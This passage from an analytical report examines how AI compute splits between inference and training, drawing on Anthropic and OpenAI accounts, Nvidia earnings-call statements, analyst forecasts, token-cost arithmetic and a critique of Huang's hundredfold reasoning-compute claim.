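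If it is right, serving cost Anthropic less than $3 billion in six months. Revenue in the second quarter alone was $11.6 billion, so serving took less than 26 cents of each dollar of revenue, compared with 60 cents in 2025. Cheaper serving, higher prices, or a different treatment of free users or of payments to cloud partners could explain the drop. In any case, inference's share of compute spending fell while Anthropic's sales were growing extremely fast. Spending on serving ran at no more than 2.2 times its 2025 rate. If the rest of the compute spending went to R&D, R&D spending ran at 2.9 times its 2025 rate or more.

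A low inference share is to be expected in a company that grows this fast. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending quadruples every year and OpenAI's triples. If serving each model over the following year costs as much as developing it did, serving makes up just 20% of each year's compute spending when that spending grows fourfold.

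Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure kept rising in the third quarter, reaching $9.9 billion, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). This was 58% of revenue, up from 48% the quarter before. Anthropic bought about half of the compute under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. If short-term capacity costs, say, 50% more and makes up half of the spending, it provides only 40% of the chip-hours. The division between inference and training could therefore look quite different in spending than in chip-hours, depending on which work runs on the short-term capacity.

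Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that safety work took about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute in the week of 13–20 July. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company chose to measure compute partly because it is one of the easier inputs to AI research for outsiders to verify.

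Two accounts disagree about what a second number, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports it as the share of R&D compute used for AI-led research. A Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), describes it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-led research. Either way, these percentages cover only R&D compute and don't show how much compute goes to serving.

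Anthropic's R&D appears to include a good deal of inference. PyTorchKR reports that about 30,000 AI agents were active at once on the company's most used internal platform in August, so measuring how its chips were used would show a higher inference share than its accounts do.

### Models that run on a partner's machines

Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which the two developers have recorded differently. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own products, such as the Copilot assistant. Epoch AI explains that before 2026, OpenAI counted only its 20% cut of those sales as revenue and did not pay for the compute. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, pays for the compute, and records the partner's cut as an expense.

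Epoch's high estimate is that Microsoft's machines would add about 25% to OpenAI's compute. If all of that was inference and cost about as much per unit as OpenAI's own compute, it would raise inference's 2025 share from 54% to 63%. For 2024, Epoch thought Microsoft had probably spent less on running the models than OpenAI had. Even if Microsoft had spent as much, inference's share that year would have been only 42%, still less than R&D's. Since April 2026 OpenAI has received no revenue from the models that Microsoft hosts, so this inference may no longer appear in its accounts.

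Anthropic's figures need the opposite correction. Epoch infers from the partners' $360 million cut in 2025 that they sold about $1 billion of access to Claude, and that serving those customers took roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. Excluding that compute, as OpenAI's accounts would have done, lowers Anthropic's 2025 inference share from 40% to about 33%. Separately, if The Information's 40% margin was calculated after deducting the partners' cut, inference compute cost $2.3 billion instead of $2.7 billion, and the inference share was 36% before any other correction.

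### How much of the world's compute this covers

OpenAI and Anthropic are the largest companies whose accounts can be used to split compute between inference and training, but other organizations use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30%. The AI laboratories inside Google and Meta used perhaps another 15%, so the five largest developers together probably used less than half. These estimates are rough, partly because chips take months to install after a sale and Google and Meta don't publish how much compute their laboratories use.

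The rest of the world's compute runs recommendation systems, language models from smaller developers, and models for images, robotics and biology, among other things. Its split could be very different, as Google's three-fifths share for inference across all its machine learning suggests. If the five developers had 45% of the world's compute and used 40% of it for inference, the world's inference share would be about 35% with everyone else at 30%, and about 57% with everyone else at 70%.

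## What chip sellers and analysts say, and whether reasoning models shift the balance

Most users of AI chips publish nothing about how they divide them between inference and training. Nvidia sells to nearly all the large users, so investors have asked it for the split.

### Nvidia's 40%

Nvidia estimated the share of its data center revenue that came from inference on at least three earnings calls in 2024. (The call titles use Nvidia's fiscal years, which end in January, so fiscal 2025 was mostly calendar 2024.) On 21 February, in the *NVDA Q4 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), its finance chief, Colette Kress, estimated that over the past year "approximately 40% of data center revenue was for AI inference". In May, in the *NVDA Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, the company said that over the latest four quarters "inference drove about 40% of our Data Center revenue". On 28 August, in the *NVDA Q2 2025 Earnings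 Call* (2024), Kress raised the estimate to "more than 40%".

Inference revenue grew fast over those months, even though its share hardly moved. Data centre revenue was $47.5 billion in the year to January 2024 and, adding up the quarters, about $82 billion in the year to July. At a 40% share, inference revenue rose from $19 billion to $33 billion. Revenue from everything else grew at about the same rate.

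Joe Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, found the February figure higher than he expected and asked how Nvidia had measured it, since customers use some of the same GPUs for both training and inference. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said it was "probably understated" "but we estimated it". He talked about new products such as ChatGPT and about recommendation systems, which companies were moving from ordinary processors to GPUs, but he didn't describe a method or answer Moore's question about the year before.

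When a company moves its recommendation systems from CPUs to Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's inference revenue rises even if the company makes no more predictions. Inference could therefore become a larger share of Nvidia's revenue while its share of all computing stayed the same.

Nvidia can only estimate the split because a sale doesn't determine how the buyer will use the chip. Its *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* describes Hopper, its main chip platform at the time, as used for both training and inference. Large cloud providers, which rent many of their chips to other companies, accounted for more than half of data centre revenue that quarter. A chip's use can also change. Another analyst on the February call asked whether training clusters would later be used for inference, and Huang called this "the really cool part", because new software keeps making the older chips more useful.

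Training accounted for less than the remaining 60%, because data centre revenue also includes networking equipment and chips for jobs such as database processing. If a fifth of the revenue was for work that was neither training nor inference, training would have accounted for 40%, the same share as inference.

### From 40% to a "vast majority"

The August 2024 figure appears to be the last percentage Nvidia gave. On 26 February 2025, Huang said in the *NVDA Q4 2025 Earnings Call* that "the vast majority of our compute today is actually inference".

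If the 75% figure refers to a year's revenue, it is inconsistent with the earlier estimates. Nvidia's data centre revenue was $115.2 billion in the year to January 2025, of which about $49 billion came in the first half. If inference accounted for 40% of first-half revenue, it would have had to bring in about $67 billion in the second half to reach 75% for the year. That is slightly more than Nvidia's total data centre revenue for those six months.

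Huang may have meant the most recent orders, or the work chips were doing at the time, including chips sold years earlier. He may also have counted the text that models generate during training. In the same answer, he said that AI models were "generating tokens to train AI models" and that this stage now took more computation than pre-training. Any of these would make his statement more plausible, but they are different measurements, and only the first is close to what Nvidia estimated in 2024.

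Kress said on that call that customers had earmarked many of the early GB200 systems, Nvidia's newest at the time, for inference, which had not happened with a new generation before. CoreWeave's customers typically use new chips for training first, so this is a change, though "many" could still mean less than half.

On later earnings calls, Nvidia described growth in inference without giving its share of revenue. In the *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in May 2026, Kress spoke of an "inflection in inference demand". Nvidia also began to break down its data centre revenue by type of customer, with $38 billion from the largest cloud and consumer internet companies and $37 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. Both groups train and run models, so this breakdown doesn't show inference's share. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia's data centre revenue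 was $107.6 billion, so an error of ten percentage points in inference's share would change the estimate of inference revenue by almost $11 billion.

### When analysts expect a crossing

Market analysts disagree by almost a decade about when inference overtakes training. The technology research firm Futurum puts the two at parity in 2024. The consultancy McKinsey expects inference to dominate by 2030, and the market research firm ABI Research expects it to overtake training by 2033.

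Small differences in what analysts count can produce a spread that wide. If inference's share rises by two points a year, an analyst whose definition puts it ten points lower will expect it to overtake training five years later. Leaving out work that is neither training nor inference could alone raise Nvidia's figure for inference from 40% to 50%.

The widely repeated claim that inference takes two-thirds of compute matches a forecast that the consultancy Deloitte published in late 2025. Deloitte put inference at a third of AI compute in 2023 and half in 2025, and predicted about two-thirds for 2026. Some people now quote that prediction as a finding.

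The forecast is also bold, because moving from half to two-thirds raises the ratio of inference to training from 1:1 to 2:1. Inference therefore has to grow by twice as large a factor as training within a year. If training compute doubles, inference compute must quadruple. That could happen across the whole industry, but at Anthropic, R&D spending grew faster than spending on serving in the first half of 2026.

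### What a token costs

Forecasts of inference spending depend on the cost of producing a token. In February 2023, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis made an early and much-quoted estimate that OpenAI needed 28,936 of Nvidia's A100 chips to serve ChatGPT, at a hardware cost of $694,444 a day, or 0.36 cents per query.

The daily cost works out at $1 per chip-hour. Dividing that daily cost by 0.36 cents per query gives about 193 million queries a day, each using about 13 seconds of one chip's time. The estimate's accuracy depends on its guesses about traffic and about how many chips each query occupies, because OpenAI had published neither.

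The same method gives a cost per token, which is a chip's hourly cost divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. A chip that costs $3 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens a second at full load, but is busy only half the time, produces 1.8 million tokens an hour at $1.67 per million. Doubling either the throughput or the share of time the chip is busy halves the cost per token.

In February 2026 Nvidia cited results from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's benchmark, showing its GB300 system achieving up to 50 times the performance per watt of Hopper and up to 35 times lower cost per token. Cost presumably fell by less because the newer system costs more per watt it draws. Software has also improved throughput. Kress said in May 2026 that the GB300's throughput had increased 2.7-fold in six months, cutting its cost per token by 60%.

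"Up to" matters because the cost per token on the same machine can vary widely with the model, the length of the prompts and how fast each user's answer has to appear. A benchmark of this kind measures the cost of a token, but not how many tokens customers want or how much of the fleet is used for R&D.

### Huang's hundredfold claim

In his keynote at Nvidia's annual GTC conference on 18 March 2025, Huang said the computation needed because of reasoning and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) was "easily 100 times more than we thought we needed this time last year".

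He argued that a reasoning model might generate ten times as many tokens because it works through a problem before answering. Users won't wait ten times as long, so by his reasoning the chips must also generate the tokens ten times faster, for a combined factor of a hundred.

To illustrate the first step, he showed two models working out a wedding seating plan under several constraints. Llama 3.3 70B, a conventional model from Meta, gave a wrong answer in fewer than 500 tokens. R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, used more than 8,000 tokens and answered correctly.

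The gap in operations is smaller than the gap in tokens. Llama uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token, while R1 activates 37 billion of its 671 billion. At two operations per active parameter per token, R1's sixteen times as many tokens take only about eight or nine times as many operations. R1 does need far more memory, since all 671 billion parameters have to be available. The comparison also uses a single demonstration puzzle rather than a sample of requests, and many requests, such as translating a sentence, don't need thousands of tokens of reasoning.

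The second step, multiplying by ten again for speed, is harder to accept. Generating ten times as many tokens in the same time takes ten times the computing power, and so ten times the total computation. Multiplying again counts the same increase twice, unless faster generation requires more computing capacity per token.

Faster answers do take more chip time per token to some extent, because they usually require smaller batches of requests, so fewer users share each read of the model's parameters from memory. If serving people ten times faster takes ten times as much chip time per token, the hundredfold figure is right for chip-hours, though not for operations. The size of the increase depends on the hardware, and Nvidia designs its newer systems to reduce it.

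Three weeks earlier, on the February earnings call, Huang had used the same figure for a different comparison. He said that the number of tokens and the inference compute needed were already a hundred times those of the early one-shot models, which answer without intermediate steps. Kress was more cautious, saying that reasoning "can require" 100 times more compute per task. The keynote's claim is harder to check than either because it compares needs with what people expected in 2024, and Huang did not say whose expectations he meant or how much compute those people had expected to need.

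Nvidia has an obvious interest in the claim. Data centres accounted for about 93% of its revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If developers learn to train models cheaply, long answers give investors another reason to expect chip sales to grow. On the February 2025 call, one analyst asked whether DeepSeek's innovations had changed Huang's view of demand. A year later, when analysts asked whether cloud companies could sustain capital spending of nearly $700 billion a year, Huang argued that compute and revenue are essentially the same thing, as Gerut (2026) reports.

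Some of the sellers' revenue estimates are very optimistic. In the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said that $3 million of GB200 equipment could generate $30 million in token revenue, and called it a tenfold return. That figure doesn't subtract the cost of electricity, buildings or model development, and it assumes that customers buy all the tokens. In 2025, OpenAI earned about $1.50 for each dollar it spent on inference.

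Still, chip sales since the keynote fit the prediction that AI would need much more compute. Nvidia's quarterly data centre revenue tripled between January 2025 and October 2026. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that in November 2026 management raised its growth outlook for the next fiscal year from 70% to roughly 75%. But sales growth alone isn't enough to confirm that inference's share of compute is growing.

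### From more tokens to a larger share

A hypothetical developer spends 30 units on inference and 70 on R&D. Its inference spending is the number of requests, times the number of tokens per answer, times the cost per token. Reasoning models directly raise the number of tokens per answer, but the other two factors change as well.

| Scenario | Tokens per answer | Cost per token | Requests | Inference | R&D | Inference share of spending |
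|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Every answer is ten times longer | 10 | 1 | 1 | 300 | 70 | 81% |
| Only a fifth of answers are ten times longer | 2.8 on average | 1 | 1 | 84 | 70 | 55% |
| Every answer is longer, tokens get cheaper | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Requests also triple | 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 90 | 70 | 56% |
| R&D triples too | 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 90 | 210 | 30% |
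| The same, with answers a hundred times longer | 100 | 0.1 | 3 | 900 | 210 | 81% |

If inference starts at 30% of spending and R&D at 70%, inference passes half once the ratio of inference to R&D spending has risen about 2.3-fold. Longer answers can easily cause that if nothing else changes. But a tenfold increase in tokens may raise inference's share to 81% or leave it at 30%, depending on how quickly tokens become cheaper and how the research budget changes.

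Nvidia's own claims show how much the cost per token matters. On the call where Kress said reasoning could take up to 100 times the compute per task, she also said the cost of inference had fallen 200-fold in two years. If both figures are right, a reasoning answer that used 100 times the compute in 2025 cost half as much as a conventional answer in 2023. With the same number of requests and the same R&D, the developer's 30 units of inference would become 15, and its inference share would fall to 18%.

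The three factors also affect each other. Cheaper tokens encourage people to make more requests and developers to let models reason for longer. Expensive answers discourage both, and a developer may respond by limiting how often customers can use its best model. Better answers can save some tokens, since a user who gets a wrong seating plan from a conventional model may ask again several times.

Chip supply sets another limit. A developer with 100 units of capacity can't run 300 units of inference alongside 70 of R&D, even if its customers want longer answers. It has to obtain more chips, take them from research or turn customers away. Capacity was tight in the spring of 2026, when Kress said the price of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, had risen 20% since the start of the year. Such scarcity raises the cost of both inference and R&D, so it doesn't favour either by itself.

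R&D compute will probably grow too, because developers train reasoning models on text that the models generate. Longer reasoning therefore increases the compute needed for each practice attempt in training as well as for each answer to a customer. Kress said in February 2025 that training after the pre-training stage, together with the customisation of models by many companies, could collectively demand "orders of magnitude more compute than pre-training". That August, she said that reasoning and agents required orders of magnitude more "training and inference compute". Her August claim implies that both training and inference will grow, but not that inference will grow faster.

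Google said its products and services processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in the spring of 2024 and more than 1,300 trillion in October 2025, about 130 times as many. These totals include tokens in prompts, which take less compute to process than tokens in answers, and small models process many of them. The energy used by the median Gemini prompt also fell 33-fold over one year of that period, so Google's total energy use for inference may have grown by much less than 130 times.

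OpenAI's figures allow a closer comparison of token volume with spending. In early 2024 the whole company generated about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 130 billion tokens. In October 2025 it reported that outside developers' software was processing 6 billion tokens a minute through its service, or 8.6 trillion a day. That is about 65 times as many, though the comparison is rough because the later figure includes prompts and leaves out ChatGPT. The company's inference spending rose less than fivefold between 2024 and 2025, but that was still enough to double inference's share.

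Reasoning models probably contributed to that rise, but so did a growing number of users, and the totals don't separate the two. At Anthropic, where customers also use reasoning models heavily, the share fell.
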